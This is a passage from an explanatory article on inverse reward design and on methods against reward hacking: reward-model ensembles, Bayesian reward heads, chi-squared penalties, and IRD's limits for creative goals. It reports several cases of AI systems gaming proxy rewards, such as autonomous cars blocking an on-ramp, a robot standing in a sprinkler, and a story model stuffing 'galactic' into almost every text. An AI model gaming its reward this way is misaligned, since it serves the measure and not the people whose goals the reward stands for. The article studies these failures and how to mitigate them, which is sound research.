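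IRD could use the records of such a search. They contain the exact environment, the rejected alternatives and the behaviour each one produced, which human designers rarely write down. However, GPT-5 made the choices in these records, so an inverse method would recover what GPT-5 scores highly and would still need a model of how those scores relate to what the person wants. Shi and Knox avoid this step by asking the person directly.

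### A trained policy for every alternative

The Reward Design Agent shows why exact IRD is hard to apply at this scale. In Lavaland, a planner could quickly compute the behaviour under each alternative reward, but here each alternative needs its own training run. For one tabletop task, the agent trains four policies in each of five rounds, with 50 million simulated steps per policy, or a billion steps in total. Replacing the 10,100 planning runs in the earlier sampling example with training runs of this length would take about 500 times as many steps.

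With a learned reward model, one can't even list the alternatives, since they include every possible setting of millions or billions of weights.

There are cheaper approximations. If the agent simply picks the best of n answers, one can generate the answers once and let every alternative reward choose from the same pool. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating them would not have to be repeated. For a model trained with the usual penalty, theory gives the ideal result directly:

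π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y) / τ)

Here π₀ is the original model, y is an answer, and τ is the strength of the penalty. One could therefore estimate a reward's effect by reweighting stored answers. But the stored answers include only those that the original model is reasonably likely to write, while training can lead to answers it would almost never write. This makes the estimate least reliable for the rewards that go most badly wrong.

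Several papers about language models cite IRD, including *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which presents a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining a model's objectives. But no published work appears to run IRD itself on a large language model. Researchers have instead used parts of the idea, mainly uncertainty about the reward and distrust of a proxy reward in unfamiliar situations.

### Ensembles that penalize disagreement

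The simplest way to represent uncertainty about a learned reward is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data from different random starting points, and used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using the lowest score applies the worst-case rule from Lavaland to whole answers.

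When used to select the best of many answers, the ensembles improved the true score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model, and by about 75 per cent when a quarter of the comparisons had the wrong label. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

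Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an opponent who can make low rewards more probable but pays a price for departing from what the ensemble believes. The resulting score is

−τ log E[exp(−R / τ)]

When τ is very large, the opponent has no effect and the combined score is the average of the ensemble's scores. As τ approaches zero, the combined score approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If the ensemble's scores follow a bell curve, the combined score equals their average minus 1/(2τ) times their variance.

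Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2, while all ten score a plainer answer at 0.5. With τ = 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Disputed answer | Plain answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.20 | 0.50 | disputed |
| Lowest score | −2.00 | 0.50 | plain |
| Average minus half the variance | −0.08 | 0.50 | plain |
| Formula with an opponent | −0.46 | 0.50 | plain |

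The variance rule can be too pessimistic. With τ = 0.25, it gives the disputed answer a score of −3.92, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores, while the full formula gives −1.60.

The same paper also derives a formula without an opponent, by treating the choice of answers as Bayesian inference. This formula, τ log E[exp(R / τ)], has the opposite signs and *raises* the score of the disputed answer to 1.78. The result bears on Hadfield-Menell's question about what makes risk aversion the right policy, because in this derivation caution comes from assuming an opponent and uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and their formula is only as reliable as the probabilities put into it.

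### Bayesian reward models

An ensemble has the same reference-point problem as the cautious robot. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so two networks can agree on every difference even if one scores every answer 30 points higher. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, points out that such offsets can make the ensemble look far more uncertain than it is. It recommends adding a term to the training objective that pulls each network's scores towards zero, a step it says researchers often overlook.

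One of the methods it compares is especially close to IRD. The *Bayesian linear head* takes the numbers z that a language model computes internally for an answer and treats them as features of a linear reward. The weights start with a bell-shaped prior, and the comparisons narrow it. The uncertainty about an answer's score is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how narrow the prior is. H grows only in directions in which the compared answers differed. If no pair differed in some feature, its weight stays as uncertain as it was at the start, like the weight on lava.

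The uncertainty estimate can also detect the conditions that lead to reward hacking. Suppose the preferred answer in each of 99 comparisons was one unit higher in both accuracy and length. With λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.10 for an answer with one unit of each, but 0.71 for an answer with one unit of length and none of accuracy, because the comparisons never separated the two features. A cautious rule would therefore lower the score of the long, inaccurate answer. This example assumes that the language model's internal numbers keep accuracy and length separate, though nobody designed them to.

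*RewardUQ* tested this method and three others on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The linear head did best in most settings, but not all. Starting from a model already tuned to predict preferences made a large difference, and larger models tended to be overconfident. These tests measured how well the uncertainty estimates matched errors on a benchmark, so they don't show whether using them prevents reward hacking during training.

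Bayesian reward models for language models go back at least to *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024). A recent successor, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations. Like inverse reward design, both papers use a posterior over rewards, but they base it on evidence other than the designer's choice of a proxy reward.

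### Errors that every judge shares

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only the errors that some members avoid. In the example with accuracy and length, five networks might all learn to reward length because it is easier to detect. They would then agree completely, even though the data don't show which feature people care about.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal such a shared error. If each answer's true quality were higher by some amount h, which can differ from answer to answer, and every judge's error on that answer were lower by the same h, the scores would be exactly the same.

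Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If all the judges' errors are equally large and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of n judges is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + 0.5(n − 1)) independent ones. Five judges are then as accurate as 1.7 independent judges, and a hundred are as accurate as just under two.

Having several judges apply the same rubric protects against misreadings of the rubric but not against its omissions. If the rubric doesn't mention invented references, for example, judges that follow it faithfully won't subtract points for them. IRD could leave the value of invented references uncertain, provided that its candidate rewards included them as a feature.

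Detecting an error that all the judges share requires a measure of quality from outside the panel. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this measure looks exactly like a shared error. They recommend using two measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of correctness and a separate judge.

### Trusting a proxy near familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a different part of IRD in *Correlated Proxies*. They suggest that designers imagine typical behaviour and write a reward that captures their goal within that range. A reward model trained on comparisons is similar, since it should be accurate for the kind of answers people compared. In both cases, one can trust the proxy near the behaviour it was written for or trained on, but should distrust it elsewhere.

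Their definition starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

ρ = E[(R̃ − mean of R̃)(R − mean of R)] / (σ̃σ) > 0

Here R̃ is the proxy reward, R is the true reward, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

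In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars join human traffic. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed means shorter journeys. But autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed block a motorway's on-ramp, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them on the ramp wait indefinitely.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy's value:

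J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(π, π₀), with λ = σ̃√(1 − ρ²)

J is the average reward under policy π, and π₀ is the base policy. The χ² divergence compares μ(s, a), how often the new policy takes action a in state s, with μ₀(s, a), how often the base policy does:

χ² = E[μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1], averaged over what the new policy does

The penalty is zero when ρ = 1 and grows as the correlation weakens. RLHF normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of √χ², and it rises much more slowly for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose the new policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1 per cent of the base policy's time. Then √χ² is 4.9 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the base policy's share is only 0.01 per cent, √χ² rises to 50 but the KL divergence only to 3.9.

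Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and let G be the proxy's gain over the base policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

(G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of G = 2 and χ² = 5, the lower bound on true improvement is 0.82, so the new policy must be better than the base policy. If the same proxy gain required χ² = 16, the bound would be −0.5 and the new policy might be worse.

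They compared penalties in several simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

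The glucose result shows why the penalty should cover states as well as actions. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives single answers, but would differ for an agent that works over many turns.

These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it requires the true reward. The method also penalizes harmless novelty, as a novelty detector does. Its penalty is infinite for anything the base policy never encounters, so Alice's robot would avoid harmless new flowers as well as lava.

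### Candidate rewards return

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bring back a set of candidate rewards. They consider every reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same units as before, the worst case is

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²)

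For ρ = 0.8, G = 2 and χ² = 5, this gives 1.0, a stronger guarantee than 0.82.

Another version allows only linear rewards over known features, so it closely resembles IRD with worst-case planning. It also identifies the weights that would do the most damage, showing engineers where the proxy is vulnerable. Unlike IRD, however, it derives the candidate rewards from an assumed correlation and does not use the designer's choice of proxy to infer which candidates are more probable.

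In the experiments, both versions had better worst-case results than the earlier method. The linear version lost some of this advantage when the true reward depended on features it had not been given. IRD also does worse when its candidates lack a feature. In the language-model test, an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy and had a lower worst-case score than the new method. The worst possible reward has no lower limit in situations the base policy never visits, so these worst-case scores leave out runs that enter such situations, including the lava case.

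Keeping a model close to familiar behaviour can also make reward hacking worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data hacked their rewards more when they later continued learning from live feedback.

### The right reward and the right policy

All of these methods try to improve the reward or the way training uses it, but even a perfectly inferred reward would not guarantee an agent that pursues it. The robot in Lavaland plans afresh on each new map, so if it learned that Alice minds lava, it would immediately start going around it. A language model trained with reinforcement learning is normally affected by the reward only during training and doesn't consult it when answering. If no training situation contained anything like lava, inferring the right weight for it would change nothing unless somebody also added such situations.

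A system that generates several answers and picks one with a reward model uses the reward at the moment of acting. It can still exploit the reward's errors, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to adjust how hard it searches for a high-reward answer.

Training may also fail to produce good behaviour from a correct reward. Lee and colleagues included a baseline that rewarded the robot only when it met the benchmark's own test of success. This reward matched the test exactly, but the human-designed rewards, including this one, largely failed on the humanoid tasks. With such a reward, a robot that almost never succeeds by chance gets almost no feedback to learn from.

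In a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, Laidlaw and colleagues found that training on a flawed proxy with the χ² penalty produced a policy that scored higher on the true reward than one trained on the true reward itself (9.17 versus 8.54). The proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Anyone who judged the two rewards by these scores alone would conclude that the flawed one described the goal better.

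## Open-ended creative goals

Suppose Alice asks an agent to write her a short story. Many very different stories could please her. She would be disappointed by one that closely followed stories she already knows, and she may not know what kind she wants until she has read a few drafts. A goal with these three properties is an *open-ended creative goal*.

An open-ended goal is different from an open-ended *system*. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) defines such a system as one that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable for an observer. Novel means that, however good the observer's predictions are now, some later output will be harder to predict. Learnable means that the observer's predictions improve as they see more outputs. This rules out television static, which never becomes easier to predict. Alice wants one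 good story, not an endless supply, but she also wants something that she would not have predicted but can make sense of.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that AI developers mostly optimize what they can measure, and that he hoped methods like IRD would make it easier to pursue more qualitative goals. A good story is one such goal, but nobody appears to have published a test of IRD on a creative task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in grid worlds, and later researchers used flights, robot arms and cars. The case against using IRD for creative goals therefore rests on the method's premises, although experiments with other kinds of reward are relevant to parts of that case.

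IRD with cautious planning works best when good behaviour resembles what the designer has already tested, when the features include everything she values, when her true reward stays the same, and when she needs a single best-scoring answer. A request for a story can violate all four conditions.

### The draft that the agent won't write

Suppose the agent describes each draft by two features, craft and novelty. Alice has tested her reward only on conventional drafts, all with a novelty of 0. The agent knows that the weight on craft is 1, but thinks the weight on novelty is equally likely to be +3 or −3. It can write draft X, with craft 5 and novelty 0, or draft Y, with craft 4 and novelty 2.

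| True novelty weight | Posterior probability | Score of draft X | Score of draft Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 5 | −2 |
| Average | | 5 | 4 |
| Worst case | | 5 | −2 |

The agent writes draft X whether it plans for the average or for the worst case. If it could learn the weight first, it would write Y when Alice likes novelty and X when she doesn't, for an average score of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5. Not knowing the weight therefore lowers the expected score by 2.5.

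The posterior over scores is widest for the most original work. The two possible scores of draft Y are 12 points apart, and with a novelty of 4 they would be 24 apart. A worst-case planner subtracts 3 points for each unit of novelty, so a draft with a novelty of 2 would need a craft score above 11 to beat draft X. The choice of reference point makes no difference here. If the agent uses its training behaviour as the reference point, which worked best in Lavaland, it falls back on stories like the ones Alice has already read. This is the pot-of-gold limitation again, but it is more serious here because a story with nothing new in it has partly failed, while Alice's robot could do its job without ever finding gold.

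Even odds are arguably unfair to the method, since a person who asks for an original story has already shown that she values novelty. Her request could easily justify putting the probability of +3 above 58 per cent, in which case draft Y has the higher average and a planner that uses averages would choose it. A worst-case planner would still choose X as long as its sample included −3.

But even if Alice likes novelty in general, her earlier choices don't show which kinds she would enjoy. A story told backwards, a story without verbs and a story narrated by a bridge are all unlike what she has read. A single positive weight also can't express that she wants some novelty but not too much. With a weight of +3 on novelty, a page of random letters with a craft of 0 and a novelty of 10 would score 30, three times as much as draft Y. *Automating Creativity* (2024) argues that a reward for creative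 quality should balance novelty against value instead of maximizing novelty. A linear reward can do this only with an added feature, such as the square of novelty.

### Qualities that have no feature

Readers do not usually judge stories by adding a score for craft to a score for novelty, though using these two features keeps the arithmetic simple. *Automating Creativity* notes that customers find it easy to say whether they like a creative work and much harder to say why. If Alice can't name what she likes, an engineer will have trouble turning it into a feature.

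Suppose Alice loves draft Y because its narrator is obviously lying, and the agent has no feature for that. The agent concludes that she likes novelty, so it writes another story that is just as unusual but has an honest narrator, and Alice finds it dull. The agent has made the same kind of mistake as the robot that had no feature for wet grass, but here even Alice might not be able to say what was missing.

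A neural network might learn such qualities from people's comparisons without anyone naming them. Tests of this have had mixed results. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, used 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, filtered to remove most of the obvious differences, such as grammatical and factual errors. Trained annotators had scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the preferred text 52.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. On an established benchmark that emphasizes safety, facts and following instructions, reward models reach 95 per cent.

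The average makes these models look more uniformly bad than they are. One of them was right on 62.6 per cent of the 1,200 English pairs, which is far too many to be luck. Two models have identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error, though leaving out one row would raise the average only to 53.5. The most dramatic figure, 18.2 per cent for one model on Chinese poetry, equals two correct answers out of eleven. All but one of the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre probably contains too few pairs to support much of a conclusion.

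Models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The best got 81.8 per cent on the English pairs and 73.3 per cent on the Chinese ones. The abstract gives 81.8 per cent as the result for this type of model, but the three the researchers tested averaged about 65 per cent across both languages. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7 per cent agreement with human preferences for another model that compares two texts directly. Models can evidently learn some of what readers like about creative writing.

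A reward model's accuracy also depends on where the test stories come from. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit users' preferences, and these models predicted those preferences better than general-purpose language models did. But when people compared newly generated stories, they disagreed with the reward model about 40 per cent of the time.

Some of this disagreement is between people. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on everyday subjective tasks. Their accuracy ranged only from 60.0 to 68.7 per cent, although they differed by up to 25 points on tasks with correct answers. The paper cites earlier research in which people agreed only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and concludes that no unified human preference exists. A model of average taste could therefore be as accurate as possible and still be wrong about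 Alice. IRD is at least meant to infer what a particular designer wants.

### Goals that form during the work

IRD assumes that the true reward already exists when the designer writes the proxy, even if she expresses it badly. But people doing creative work often find their goal along the way.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures by picking the ones they like, which the software then combines and mutates. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding variations on a picture that resembled an alien's face. He noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car, and he soon bred a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. An agent that had studied his earlier choices might reasonably have concluded that he wanted alien faces and discarded the picture with the lowered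 eyes.

IRD has trouble with such a change because it multiplies all the evidence together as if it were about the same reward. Suppose Alice compares a comic draft with a sad one five times, and the kind she wants is always worth 2 points more to her. With β = 1, each choice multiplies the odds that she wants the kind she picked by 7.4. She picks the comic draft three times, is then moved by a sad one, and picks the sad draft twice. If the agent started with even odds, it treats the last two choices as mistakes and is still 88 per cent sure that she wants a comic story.

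*Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022), however, argues that people who seem to innovate without an objective usually have a very high-level one. For example, Elvis Presley and his band were trying to record a good song when he discovered a new sound in the studio, though the discovery has been used to show the value of having no objective. On this view, Alice's true reward was "a good story" throughout, and reading the sad draft only taught her what she would count as good. That would preserve the assumption of a fixed true reward, but an agent can't measure "a good story". An engineer would still have to break it down into features such as tone, and Alice's weights on those features did change.

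Stanley's surprise led him to an algorithm called *novelty search*, which selects whatever differs most from what it has already found, without regard to any goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), novelty search clearly outperformed a search guided by the objective at getting through mazes and at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Lehman and Stanley explain that an objective can be *deceptive*. For example, if a maze has a dead end right beside the exit, a search that rewards closeness to the exit will keep returning to the dead end, while a search for new places will eventually leave it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less the score helps a search choose a direction, because the early steps towards the objective often look nothing like the result.

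This argument is about how to search, whereas IRD is a method for inferring what somebody wants. The maze and the walking task both had a definite goal, which let the researchers compare the searches, so the results don't show that people lack goals. They do show that an agent could infer Alice's reward perfectly and still fail to write the story she would like best, if every small step from its current draft towards that story lowers the score. Similarly, Sorg and colleagues found that their short-sighted bird caught more worms when it got an extra reward for trying something new. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes* also questions how different novelty search is from ordinary methods, since in path planning it is essentially a variant of an established goal-directed algorithm.

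### When one best answer is not enough

A reward function that scores each story separately can't reward variety. If Alice asks for ten stories and the agent adds up their scores, ten copies of the highest-scoring story get the highest total. This would be true even if the agent had inferred her taste in single stories exactly.

Something close to this happens in training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write stories for 12,414 prompts, with the reward model from *LitBench* as the only reward. Over 200 training steps, the reward kept rising, while the model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

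None of the galactic stories has to be bad on its own. Baldo and colleagues make the same point about a model they trained to write replies in clinical counselling. Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless, but the share of replies that did so grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a measure of quality applied to one output at a time cannot detect this loss of variety, because each output may be good by that measure. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) treats it as well documented that a language model's range of solutions shrinks when training maximizes a single number.

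Commercial models also write very similar stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of the request "write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of just 11 words, and about half contained a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary English novels.

Hamilton and Mimno could not fully explain this. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, and fewer than 4 per cent of the stories used to refine it contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 per cent in the examples the model learned to imitate, 8.0 per cent in the preference data, and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning. The increase fits the idea that optimizing for preferences narrows the stories, but it doesn't establish the cause. They tentatively suggest that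 models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, and settle on whatever seems safest. The prompts were also as vague as possible, though they report similar behaviour with more detailed ones.

### What a score does to human designers

People respond to a score differently from a trained model. In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) asked 353 people to design chairs on a screen by adjusting 21 settings such as leg type, dimensions and colour. Each person's goal was to make chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique. They worked for five minutes without feedback, then for five minutes with a score from 0 to 100 that changed after every adjustment. They could use the score however they liked.

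For half the participants, the score measured how closely a chair resembled those that 120 earlier participants had designed for the same goal. The others received a score that worked the same way but favoured an arbitrary kind of chair. People raised the meaningful score by 19 points on average and the arbitrary one by 10. Those with the arbitrary score also made chairs that suited their assigned goal better than before, so the score did not lead them away from that goal.

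Each person's chairs became less varied once there was a score, but the decrease was small compared with what would have happened if everyone had converged on the highest-scoring chair. Practice or tiredness may account for some of the decrease, because every participant did the phases in the same order and variety had already fallen before any score appeared.

The results for "unique" are the most relevant to IRD. Participants with the cheerful and dependable goals found the meaningful score more useful than the arbitrary one, but those with the unique goal did not. This is probably because the formula fits a bell curve to each continuous setting and gives the highest score to the average. If half of the earlier designers had made their chairs unique with legs at 0.1 on the length slider and the other half at 0.9, the score would be highest at 0.5, where the slider starts.

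The same thing could happen to an agent that learned what "original" means from past examples of original work. But the study shows less about agents than its title might suggest, since no agent optimized the score. The participants had their own idea of a cheerful chair and could ignore the score when it seemed wrong, which an agent that has only the score can't do.

### Showing drafts and asking

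In the example with the two drafts, the agent could show Alice draft Y. This is far safer than the equivalent test with lava, because she can throw a bad draft away. The agent can also use the posterior to decide what to show her. Draft Y is better if the weight on novelty is +3 and draft X is better if it is −3, so her choice between them would show which weight is right. Methods for selecting queries can find such pairs when there are more than two candidates.

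Asking helps only if Alice can judge draft Y when she sees it. Suppose her verdict is correct with probability q, and the agent follows it. The expected score is then

½[10q + 5(1 − q)] + ½[5q − 2(1 − q)] = 1.5 + 6q

This is 7.5 points if she is always right, but it exceeds draft X's 5 points only if she is right more than 58 per cent of the time. First reactions to unusual work are not always reliable, and a reader may need time with a strange story before she knows what she thinks of it.

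An engineer might have a reward model judge the draft so that Alice doesn't have to read it. If the accuracies from the tests carried over, using the average model in *Beyond Correctness*, which was right 52.7 per cent of the time, would lower the expected score below 5, so the agent should ignore it and write draft X. A model that was right 60 per cent of the time, as in the *LitBench* comparisons, would raise the expected score from 5 to 5.1. One that was right 81.8 per cent of the time would raise it to 6.4.

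People may be good at this kind of judgment. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) argues, based on Picbreeder, that people can recognize a promising intermediate step without knowing where it will lead. It proposes having novelty search generate varied candidates and a person pick the ones worth developing. The person never has to state an objective, so there is no proxy to misinterpret.

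The main drawback is the time this takes the person. If only one unusual draft in fifty pleases Alice, and the agent has no evidence about which, she will have to read fifty on average to find one she likes. Her earlier reactions can reduce that number if the agent's features include something that the good drafts have in common.

### Revising the goal as the work proceeds

An agent can also allow for Alice changing her mind. Suppose it assumes a 20 per cent chance that her preference switches between one choice and the next. If she chooses the comic draft three times and then the sad one twice, it is 92 per cent sure that she now wants a sad story, whereas the agent that assumed a fixed preference was 88 per cent sure that she wanted a comic one.

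The more flexible agent is also easier to mislead. If Alice had picked the sad draft only once, by accident, after three comic ones, this agent would already assign a 68 per cent probability to her having changed her mind. The agent with the fixed assumption would still correctly infer that she wanted a comic story, with 98 per cent probability. Estimating how often people really change their minds would require studies of people at work.

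Hadfield-Menell told Filan that, outside academic experiments, developers keep adjusting a system as their goals and the world change, rather than collecting their data once and stopping. He saw an advantage in how this family of methods builds continuing oversight into the mathematics. The two-turn version of the game that describes IRD leaves most of this out, since the designer moves only once. Sheth and colleagues argue that systems that keep producing new things especially need such updating, because guidance written for an earlier stage may no longer fit.

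Baldo and colleagues tested a way to revise the reward without a person. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 of the latest outputs, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for at most one of them. Another model then checks every new output for the penalised habits. On the creative-writing task, this raised the final benchmark score from 54.8 to 60.5, although the reward model's score was lower.

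Correcting the reward model once was not enough. In the counselling task, the researchers added about 15,000 comparisons that illustrated the bad habits to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and the language model trained on it developed mostly different habits. This is a reason to keep revising the reward model during the work. But the revisions are based on what another language model labels undesirable, and they can't correct a habit until it has appeared. The agent also wouldn't learn from this procedure that Alice has begun to prefer sad stories.

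### Making variety part of the reward

If Alice wants ten different stories, the agent can treat the whole collection as one trajectory and include variety among its features. IRD then applies as before. But if she tested her reward only by reading stories one at a time, the weight on variety is as uncertain as the weight on lava, and she would also have to judge some collections to reduce that uncertainty.

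Other researchers put variety into the reward directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes several such methods. One of them, DARLING, multiplies a measure of quality by a measure of diversity. Multiplying works better than adding for random text, which may be extremely diverse. If the text scores 10 for diversity and 0 for quality, the sum is 10 but the product is 0. *Forty Shades of Blue* instead proposes using a special marker in the input to select one of several modes of answering. The same model can then give either one good answer or a varied set, which, according to the paper, the earlier methods do not allow.

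For goals such as "unique", Nath and colleagues suggest a similar reward that gives credit for good designs in many different regions instead of favouring the middle. They also suggest rewarding novelty early in the work and fit to the goal later, when the designer is refining a single idea.

All of these rewards need a way to measure difference, and that measure is a proxy. Two stories can share almost no words and still have the same plot, so a model rewarded for different wording may give Alice ten stories about lighthouse keepers with different names. IRD could help, since the agent could treat the chosen measure as evidence of the kind of variety she wanted, but someone would first have to supply other kinds of variety as candidates.

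### Using IRD only for the constraints

The most modest reply is to let the person decide what is good and use IRD only for limits such as safety and budget. Suppose Alice asks an agent for an unusual chair. She has approved an oak chair in the past, and its safety and cost can serve as the reference point. The agent considers any design ξ that satisfies

minᵢ wᵢᵀ[φ_c(ξ) − φ_c(ξ₀)] ≥ 0

where ξ₀ is the approved chair and φ_c contains only the features that concern safety and cost. Under every sampled reward, the new chair must be at least as acceptable as the old one in these respects. Alice then chooses freely among the designs that pass.

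An oak chair with a bizarre back would pass if the chair were just as strong and cost the same, because the formula ignores its shape. A chair with glass legs would fail if Alice had never considered glass and some of the sampled rewards penalized it heavily. The agent's uncertainty about her taste no longer counts against new designs, but its uncertainty about safety still does.

This use suits the method better because Alice's concern that a chair should not collapse is unlikely to change while she looks at drafts. She can also probably say what the concern is, so an engineer can find a feature for it. A single acceptable standard is enough, because she doesn't need her chairs to vary in safety. Caution is also easier to justify when the risk is an injury than when it is a disappointing design.

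Constraints cannot always be separated from creative choices, however. New ideas often involve new materials or methods, and a cautious constraint would exclude all of them until somebody had tested them. Sheth and colleagues describe a trade-off between novelty, speed and safety. They would prioritize novelty in games and art, where mistakes usually do less harm, and accept slower work in drug discovery. In writing, a rule against copyrighted characters or adult content may affect much more than the passages it concerns. If Hamilton and Mimno have guessed correctly where the lighthouses come from, such constraints have already made stories more alike.

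A question from the agent about the glass legs is at least easier to answer than one about draft Y. An engineer can load the chair until the legs break, then tell the agent how much weight they held.
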